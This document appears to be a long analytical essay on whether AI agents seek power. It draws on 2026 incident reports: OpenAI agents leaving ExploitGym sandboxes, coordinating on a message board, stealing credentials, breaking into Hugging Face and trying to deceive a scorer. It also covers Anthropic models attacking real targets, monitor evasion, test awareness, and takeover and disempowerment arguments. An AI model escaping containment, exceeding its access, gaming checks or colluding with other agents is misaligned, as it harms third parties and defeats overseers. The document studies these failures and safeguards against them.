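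METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. It found that agents had considerable means. They could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least when the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

The evidence about motive came mostly from real incidents and cheating in METR's own tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This contrast is close to Thorstad's distinction between pursuing power at all and pursuing it without limit.

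METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment. Incidents have the advantage of being real, but people collect them because something went wrong. Unlike SysAdmin, they can therefore show that a behaviour happens but not how often.

To judge opportunity, METR looked at how the companies monitored their agents. The monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model disabled or fooled some of them with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and planning behind the attempts. Models at that time did their hard thinking in words that a monitor could read, so METR thought they would find it very difficult to disable or fool the monitors in the same way.

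METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR did not report that any rogue deployment had occurred, and it gave no probability.

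The assessment depended on the companies' cooperation, which limited its independence. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, or asked METR to remove confidential information. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions. Still, the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

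The conclusion may not hold for newer models. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Its November work on Mythos 5.2 assessed only the model's ability to do AI research. METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, which is evidence of greater means but not of greater motive or opportunity.

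### When models suspect a test

These rates apply outside tests only if models behave the same way there. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

Making a sandbox look realistic doesn't remove the problem. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, put an agent in a sandbox on its own research platform and took steps to hide what the platform was. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent still identified the institute by name, along with one of its human operators. The SysAdmin researchers looked for suspicion in what the models wrote as they worked, but a model can be suspicious without writing it down.

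Anthropic has therefore looked in its models' internal activity for signs that they suspect a test. cheema (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the records from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were connected to a choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

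Suppose Mythos 5.2 had kept all of Mythos 5's habits and avoided misuse only when it recognised a test. To lower the sandbox misuse rate from 25.8% to even 1.6%, it would have to recognise about 94% of the scenarios. That is far above 43%, although the 43% comes from a different audit, whose tools may have missed some suspicion.

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost identical rates of test awareness in the audit, 35% and 36%, but Mythos 5.1 misused what it found in 12.7% of sandbox scenarios and Opus 5.5 in no more than 1.6%. A difference in training therefore seems to explain at least that part of the fall in misuse better than suspicion of being tested does. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), however, describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because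 they know they are being evaluated.

The incident behind that disagreement shows how suspicion can make behaviour worse. AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. That is far above any model's rate of power-seeking in SysAdmin, but the rates are hard to compare because this exercise told the model to attack something, while SysAdmin gives it an administrator's ordinary work.

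AISI then recreated the exercise in a simulation to study the model's behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, for reasons that didn't support the conclusion. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. So its belief that the targets weren't real can't fully excuse what it did. The researchers recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it is in a simulation.

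Good behaviour in tests should be interpreted more cautiously. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers deliberately made a model misaligned. The model could still look largely normal on broad safety tests, and its dangerous behaviour appeared only under particular incentives. A misaligned model can therefore pass a test without recognising that it is being tested, if the test doesn't include the incentives that trigger its dangerous behaviour.

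### Low rates over many runs

A model that oversteps once in ten thousand tasks will probably pass any test of a few hundred, but it can still cause incidents regularly once it is widely used. In an account of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. All were aimed at finishing the user's task, with no sign of an independent goal. A rate just below 0.01% would still mean almost 100 such actions per million outputs, and one may be enough to do serious harm if the model obtains a credential with broad access.

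Rates this low also depend heavily on the denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts, and nothing else as severe. But three of the four came from a set of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and the rate within that set was about one in 47,000.

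In all four incidents, the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic considers the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to the exercise and didn't try to hide what they had done. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything. The much lower rate across all 481 million transcripts is no evidence that Claude would usually decline such an opportunity, since it probably had none in most of them.

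## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access and attack only the program named in its task. But some agents left their sandboxes, took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its public service. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

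OpenAI was measuring hacking skill and expected its sandboxes to hold, whereas Anthropic had deliberately weakened its own. The incident therefore provides evidence about instrumental convergence in conditions that nobody set up to test it.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents gain internet access and start an unauthorised message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet |
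| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, until the company shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in; OpenAI doesn't yet know that its agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, and a security alert leads staff to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face |
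| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its internal investigation had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

### Two months of warnings

The behaviour began in training. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, which it had no permitted way to reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online and failed, but it left a file on an internal service that many agents shared. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note there asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, and a team inside OpenAI had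 seen part of the activity.

On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board and probing the network. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and it went down. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the service, so they rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were online again and had started a new message board.

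OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response. Those in charge of the response in early July hadn't understood that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. Staff could have ended the evaluations two weeks before the break-in, but they didn't realise how much activity there was to stop. Discussions of shutdown often focus on whether a system would resist it, rather than on whether staff would recognise the need for it.

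### How many agents took part

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers produced with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

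According to The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026), Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, with no human involvement. OpenAI reports that in less than 13 hours the agents went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

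METR identified 533 agents that had been on the unauthorised message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in once it was under way. That doesn't mean the model would attack a company 90% of the time, because these agents had already found the board and stayed on it, and most had tasks they couldn't complete. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them.

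### What the investigators could see

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. It did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the removals it points out. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its editing decisions.

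The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words or word fragments long, which was far too much for three people to read. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR didn't catch them lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had. Some of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified.

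The number of messages is therefore more reliable than the findings about motives, which depend heavily on how an AI model interpreted other models' reasoning. METR still had better evidence than investigators of a human break-in usually get, because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they made decisions and OpenAI shared that reasoning in full.

### Impossible tasks and a persistent model

In an ExploitGym task, the agent must break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. It isn't always clear in advance whether a flaw can be used this way. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into as intended, so the tasks built on them are impossible.

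OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) were ones that none of its models had ever solved. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so a task that no model had solved was almost 50 times as likely to come up as one that some model had. The earlier arithmetic about seizing machines implies that a system needs the strongest aversion to breaking limits when its task is impossible.

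Many models would have given up, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In the evaluation, OpenAI also gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow. Agents that could work longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

Training had also rewarded some agents for overstepping, which fits the earlier account. OpenAI describes one agent that had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the break-in.

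Anthropic tested the same explanation in an experiment described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have, then put it in simulations based partly on the OpenAI incident. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training didn't misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

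The researchers compared the model with an earlier version of itself, so their results are good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce a model that attacks third parties to pass a test. They don't prove that OpenAI's model became dangerous in the same way. In the simulations, another AI model made up the result of every action, so the trained model never acted on a real network.

The attack on Hugging Face didn't help the agents pass. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They spent days trying to make it look as if they had obtained their flags legitimately. OpenAI's version made no such check,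 and they could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

Believing that extra access would help it is enough to tempt an AI system, even if the belief is wrong. To predict when agents will overstep, designers therefore need to know what the agents believe about their situation, including how they think people will judge their work.

### What the agents were looking for

In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to ExploitGym and said they had broken in to take test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR concluded that most of the agents were more interested in how the scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

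METR's AI readers looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment and listed every reason that appeared in their reasoning:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
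| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the readers had to choose one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

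By late August the accounts differed less. OpenAI still names the search for solutions as a main cause, but adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the grader. In both explanations, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

The difference still matters for the argument about power, because a stolen answer helps an agent with only one task, while an agent that learns to control the scorer could pass every task it marks. Agents with unrelated tasks therefore all have a reason to help. According to METR, this shared interest turned hundreds of separate attempts to cheat into one project.

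### Access, credentials and allies as means

Instrumental convergence predicts much of what happened. OpenAI had rewarded the agents for solving problems, and they then collected credentials, internet access, administrator rights and computing resources outside their sandboxes. OpenAI observed that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be "instrumentally useful" to the group. METR's finding that 66 of 100 agents wanted shared infrastructure or credentials is also consistent with this prediction.

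The agents also became allies and divided up the work, with one agent that had a large budget sending out hundreds of assignments. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. In July, agents with different tasks came to share an aim within hours, without anyone planning it. This matters because even thousands of agents breaking rules for unrelated tasks seem likely to control little unless they come to share an aim.

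Part of the reason is that agents took goals from one another. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and went ahead. Training an agent to cooperate can therefore introduce a new kind of failure if the agent doesn't learn who has the authority to instruct it.

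More surprisingly, several agents deliberately ended their runs, or risked failing their tasks, so that others could learn something about the scorer. Some believed they had already disqualified themselves. One wrote that its own utility might be near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Bostrom expected survival to lose its value when others could carry on the work, so this behavior fits his version of the thesis, though not the idea that every capable system tries to preserve itself.

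Ignorance of the limits doesn't explain the behaviour either. ExploitGym instructed the agents to use only the intended flaw, and METR found that agents often wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Woodward's remark that the AI was asked to do something and did it describes the aim correctly but omits that the agents knew their methods weren't allowed. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent alerted anyone.

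The agents understood the limit and could state it, but respecting it meant failing, and most of those on the board carried on. Thorstad could not get this evidence from his question to GPT-4o. Carlsmith had expected that understanding what people want would not be enough to make an AI act accordingly.

Access also accumulated without any single agent having to intend it. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with systems that seek power over long periods, but here short-lived agents with limited aims left behind access that later agents could use.

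### Why this falls short of a bid for power

None of this shows that the agents wanted more control than they thought would help them pass. Their plans kept returning to the scorer. The agent that had sent out many assignments hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to attack. METR reports that it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, though its transcript ends soon afterwards. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would still have had good reason to stay.

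The agents were also not fully united. They overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to pause and argued over who was in charge of what. A few refused to take part in the attack. Others took part but set limits. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the plan as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent gave it up. These cases are evidence that the models had some scruples, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

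We also can't tell what the agents would have done with more time. A large share of those on the board, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The period investigated ends before agents took administrator control of OpenAI's research cluster, so the independent evidence about their motives doesn't cover that takeover.

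OpenAI's follow-up experiments are the best evidence against a strong version of the claim. The agents in the incident ran without several safeguards that OpenAI's products have, because the company wanted to measure the most the models could do. Afterwards, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production scaffolding and system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. OpenAI's technical report calls these experiments preliminary, and in one place it says the scaffolding and prompt came from Codex, the company's coding agent, rather than ChatGPT.

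Changing the instructions and scaffolding made a large difference, which suggests that the model's behavior depended heavily on the situation rather than on a fixed drive to acquire power instilled by training. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, describing the limits likewise prevented most attempts to cross them. But developers will keep testing and training models without their production instructions, and people who run a stolen or openly released model may not use those instructions.

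A 100-fold fall is also less reassuring when one agent can draw in hundreds of others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 2,000 chance of starting a message board, so that we would expect about ten boards. If the chance falls 100-fold, there is still about a 10% probability that at least one appears. The more cautious agents would probably be slower to join it, but how much slower depends on how they respond to each other, which testing one agent at a time wouldn't reveal.

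The incident therefore supports the claim that capable agents will take access they haven't been given when it seems to help with a task. It gives much less support to the claim that they will try to keep control or extend it without limit, because these agents took over computing systems to get a test score they could already have had.

### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three of the break-ins described in the previous section. Claude already had internet access in those tests, whereas OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier, so the Anthropic cases are weaker evidence about whether models will break out of containment. They are more useful as evidence of what a model does when it starts to suspect that its target is real.

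The three models involved responded differently. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped by itself once it concluded that the company was real.

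The Mythos 5 case includes an almost textbook instrumental goal. To publish a piece of malicious software as part of the exercise, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it had a use for money, and it tried several ways to get some to pay for the number. All of them failed, but it then found a free email provider it could use and returned to the exercise. The software ran on 15 real systems before the website hosting it took it down.

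Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said it had seen no model pursuing a goal of its own. A month later, it also named two alignment failures: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to keep a convenient belief, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Neither requires an interest in power, but either could lead an agent to take control of systems it had no permission to access.

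Researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba also had a model that tried to mine cryptocurrency, which means using computing power to earn digital money. If the model needed the money to finish a task, the case resembles Mythos 5's search for a phone number. If it had no use for the money, the case is closer to that of the agent that hoarded keys, and is better evidence that training can lead a model to seek a resource for its own sake.

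## How an AI system could come to control an institution

An AI system would need more than control of an institution's computers to take over the institution. The agents in the July 2026 break-in gained administrator control of computers at two companies but never controlled either company. Staff could still talk to one another, cancel credentials and rebuild machines, and the agents had no influence over those decisions.

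Control of an institution has four main parts: authority to make decisions that others accept as valid, access to money, control of the records and messages people use to learn what is going on, and people who comply, because even an official-looking decision has no effect if nobody carries it out.

### What a hospital's computers would give an intruder

If an AI system gained administrator control of every computer in a hospital, it would control nearly all the records and messages but have much less power over everything else.

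| Part of control | What the system could do | What would stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Records and messages | Read and change patient files, rotas and emails | Paper notes, conversations and what staff remember |
| Money | Order payments from the hospital's accounts | The bank's own records, and its ability to freeze the accounts |
| Authority | Forge an order from the director | The board's right to appoint the director, and a court's power to declare the order void |
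| Compliance | Direct staff who believe the forged orders | Staff who know about the intrusion |

An AI system that ran a hospital by sending messages in the director's name could do serious harm, for example by changing the doses on prescriptions. But it could run the hospital only while staff believed the messages came from the director. If it ordered the surgeons to close a ward, one of them would probably call the director to ask why. Once the staff knew the messages were fake, they would go back to paper and the bank would freeze the hospital's accounts.

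An AI system that broke into a hospital's computers would gain much more control if the hospital had already automated most of its work. If software assigns the nurses and a robot dispenses the drugs, a forged order can take effect without fooling anyone, and staff may be unable to work without the computers.

### Seizure, influence and delegation

Seizing computers is the fastest way for an AI system to gain some control of an institution, but people will try to reverse it as soon as they notice. Its control might last longer if it influenced the people in charge. As an adviser to a director, it could choose which options she sees, leave out inconvenient figures, or flatter or threaten her. In Anthropic's fictional scenario, some models tried to blackmail an executive, which is a crude version of this approach.

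In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point to a study of AI persuasion in which people who gave in lost nothing or a small sum, such as a £20 bonus. This is good reason to doubt that a chatbot could talk a director into ruining her hospital. But an AI adviser whose advice is usually good has an easier task, because the director saves time by following its advice without checking it.

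People may also delegate control openly because the system does the work well. The hospital might let an AI system draft the nurses' rota, then approve overtime, then order drugs, and finally write the monthly report that the board reads. Each step might save money and prevent mistakes. By the end, the system would have legally gained a large share of all four parts of control. The bank would have no reason to freeze the accounts, because the hospital had approved the arrangement.

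Delegation also makes the other two routes easier. A system with wide permissions has less need to break into other systems, and a director who relies on it for information has fewer ways to find out that it has misled her.

### Why many systems failing together is worse than one

*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a world where people have delegated a great deal to AI systems. The systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most of the code, make most financial trades and would fight any war. Few people understand the details, so AI systems also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. At the leading AI companies, models already write most of the code.

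In such a world, Christiano doesn't think one misbehaving system would generally be a problem, because other systems would oppose or report it and people could correct it. He worries that all the most capable systems might have the same fault, including the ones that are supposed to report misbehavior.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten AI systems check one another's work, and each has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. On average, one of the ten is faulty, whether or not they are copies of the same model. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten systems are faulty is one in ten billion. If the systems are copies of the same model, they share any fault, so that chance is 10%. Adding more copies as monitors would not lower it.

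Faulty systems could act together without a secret agreement. Christiano compares their situation to a coup, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others will do. While people are firmly in control, a system that rebels alone will fail, so even a badly misaligned one behaves well. If it expects the others to rebel, joining them may be its best choice.

Suppose an AI system values a successful takeover at 1, continued obedience at 0 and a failed attempt at −4. Joining a takeover is then better than obeying only if the chance of success is above 80%. Systems with these values might behave well for years while the chance is 70%, then all rebel when it rises to 90%. Christiano suggests that a war could cause such a shift by making it harder for people to notice and fix problems. A few early failures could also cause it, if they persuaded other systems that people were losing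 control. A smaller shock would be enough if a joint takeover were already easier.

Small failures might alert people to the problem, and Christiano thinks laboratory experiments will probably reveal it if it is real. But he warns that if developers penalise each small failure, a model might learn only to delay misbehaving until nobody could correct it.

Christiano put the probability of outcomes like these at "tens of percent" and called his conclusions somewhat speculative. For such an outcome, AI systems would have to share a fault, recognise an opportunity and predict one another well enough to act on it. The July 2026 break-in is evidence that agents can quickly join a common effort once others have started. But those agents were pursuing a test score, and nearly all ran on the same model, so the incident doesn't show that systems from different developers would combine against people.

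### When no system seeks power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if no AI system ever sought it. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but even more because neither can run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing, and even a dictator depends on guards who could refuse an order.

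AI could remove this dependence through a series of choices that each make sense. A firm that insists on human review may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. Workers stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. Once most tax revenue comes from AI profits, a government has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive or content. In the hospital, nurses who threaten to strike have much less influence if the wards can run without them.

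Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with states that fund themselves with oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. The comparison supports only a tendency, because Norway has become rich from oil and remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that the order of events matters.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments, markets and public opinion can influence one another in harmful ways, even though they may also keep one another in check. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape both laws and attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem from one area to another. If the state supports everyone whose work AI has replaced, those people come to depend on the state as it stops needing them.

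Kulveit and colleagues describe two forms of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, and Kulveit and colleagues think this prosperity could hide the shift in economic power. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities such as food and energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy. The paper says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

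This argument hardly depends on how often models seek power, because every system in it might do exactly what its owner asked. It depends much more on AI becoming a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

There is some reason to doubt that AI will displace workers, because their share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century despite many waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may take over the complex ones too. If they are right, the past stability of workers' share is poor evidence about AI's effects. They suggest tracking the change directly, for example by measuring the share of major corporate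 decisions made by AI systems and how much money these systems spend without supervision.

### Losing a decision and losing the ability to take it back

"Disempowerment" can mean several things, and some are much worse than others. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, distinguishes three:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
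- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Humanity could have no say in most of what happens without anyone being incapacitated. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources and living well while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

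Bales also identifies a gap in the usual argument for takeover. Instrumental convergence is about the power to do things, and one party can have that power without anyone else losing it, as with the friends ordering a pizza. To conclude that people would lose out, the argument needs a further premise that AI systems would take scarce resources from them, or control them to use their labour or prevent interference.

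Controlling people might not be worth the trouble for an AI system. A weak system couldn't do it, and a very strong one might not need human workers or be threatened by them. Between these extremes, trade could work better than force, as it often does between countries, especially if people could ally with some AI systems against others. Correlated failure would make such alliances less likely, because there might be no friendly systems left. Bales finds the case for the most radical kinds of disempowerment speculative, and thinks it depends heavily on AI systems having very large-scale goals.

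His account of domination helps in judging delegation because one party can dominate another without ever using its power. Suppose a hospital's rota software works perfectly, but nobody on the staff could now write a rota without it. Whoever controls the software, whether a company or an AI system, could demand almost anything from the hospital by threatening to turn it off.

A hospital can take a decision back from an AI system only if its managers have the legal right and the technical means to remove the system, enough staff still know how to do the work, and patients would be safe during the changeover. The hospital may lose this knowledge without anyone deciding to give it up. If it stops training people to write rotas and a tenth of the staff who can write them leave each year, fewer than half remain after seven years.

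Most delegation is harmless by this standard. Hospitals pay outside firms to do their laundry and could replace them within weeks. Having staff write the rota by hand for one week a year could show a hospital whether the AI system that normally writes it is as easy to replace.

### The case that institutions will hold

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control of AI without solving alignment. They accept that AI may become ever more capable, but argue that even a very capable system gains power only if people let it. They therefore look for protection in how organisations grant authority to AI systems, rather than in the systems' goals.

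Organisations usually give AI systems control slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and steals them. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a real example, a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the doctor no longer needed a prediction. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about the next tool.

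Institutions also limit what any one member can do. The clerk who requests a payment can't approve it, and an auditor compares the accounts with the bank's records. Courts can overturn even experts' decisions. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Regulators strengthened this safeguard after a sudden crash in 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Competition can help too. The driverless-car company Cruise fell behind its more careful rival, Waymo, partly because regulators revoked Cruise's licence.

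People can enforce these limits on someone cleverer than they are. A hospital's board can suspend a surgeon even if its members could not perform an operation or follow most arguments between its surgeons. An embezzler may understand the accounts far better than the auditor does and still be unable to change the bank's copy. Institutions have always had to manage people who know more than their supervisors, and this is the best reason to expect them to cope with capable AI systems.

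Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, automatic limits, narrow permissions and reversible actions to having a person approve every action. They think that person would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less safe competitor, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. They also expect change to take decades. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

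### Speed, numbers and independence

The reply is that these checks were designed for people, who work at human speed, in limited numbers and with some independence from one another. AI systems may work faster, in larger numbers and with less independence.

Inside AI companies, AI agents already produce text far faster than people can read it. A team of agents at Anthropic produced about six billion tokens in under two weeks while rewriting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need roughly 150 years to get through that much. A computer could check the proof, but it can't check in the same way whether six billion tokens of hospital decisions were wise, so auditors would have to read small samples or use AI systems to read the rest.

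Suspending an AI agent may also achieve less than suspending a surgeon, whose decades of training cannot be copied. If a hospital board suspends one agent out of thousands, another copy with the same weights and faults may take over the task. Suspending all of them would work better, but only if the hospital could run without them.

It matters most that the checks are independent of one another. Splitting responsibility for a payment between a clerk and an approver helps prevent theft because a thief must usually corrupt both. If the same model does both jobs, and also works for the auditor and the bank, the hospital's four checks may protect it no better than one. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the danger of too little variety. They give the example of computer worms, which spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and they recommend having several regulators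 and many suppliers of AI. Christiano's argument is another reason to do this, although models from different suppliers can still share faults if their developers train them in similar ways.

Extending trust gradually works well against careless or literal-minded AI systems, since these fail early, when they can do little harm. But a system that behaves well until it has enough power to succeed would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can use AI to detect it and can examine a model's internal workings. It is still an open question how well these methods work, even if a system has done well on low-stakes tasks.

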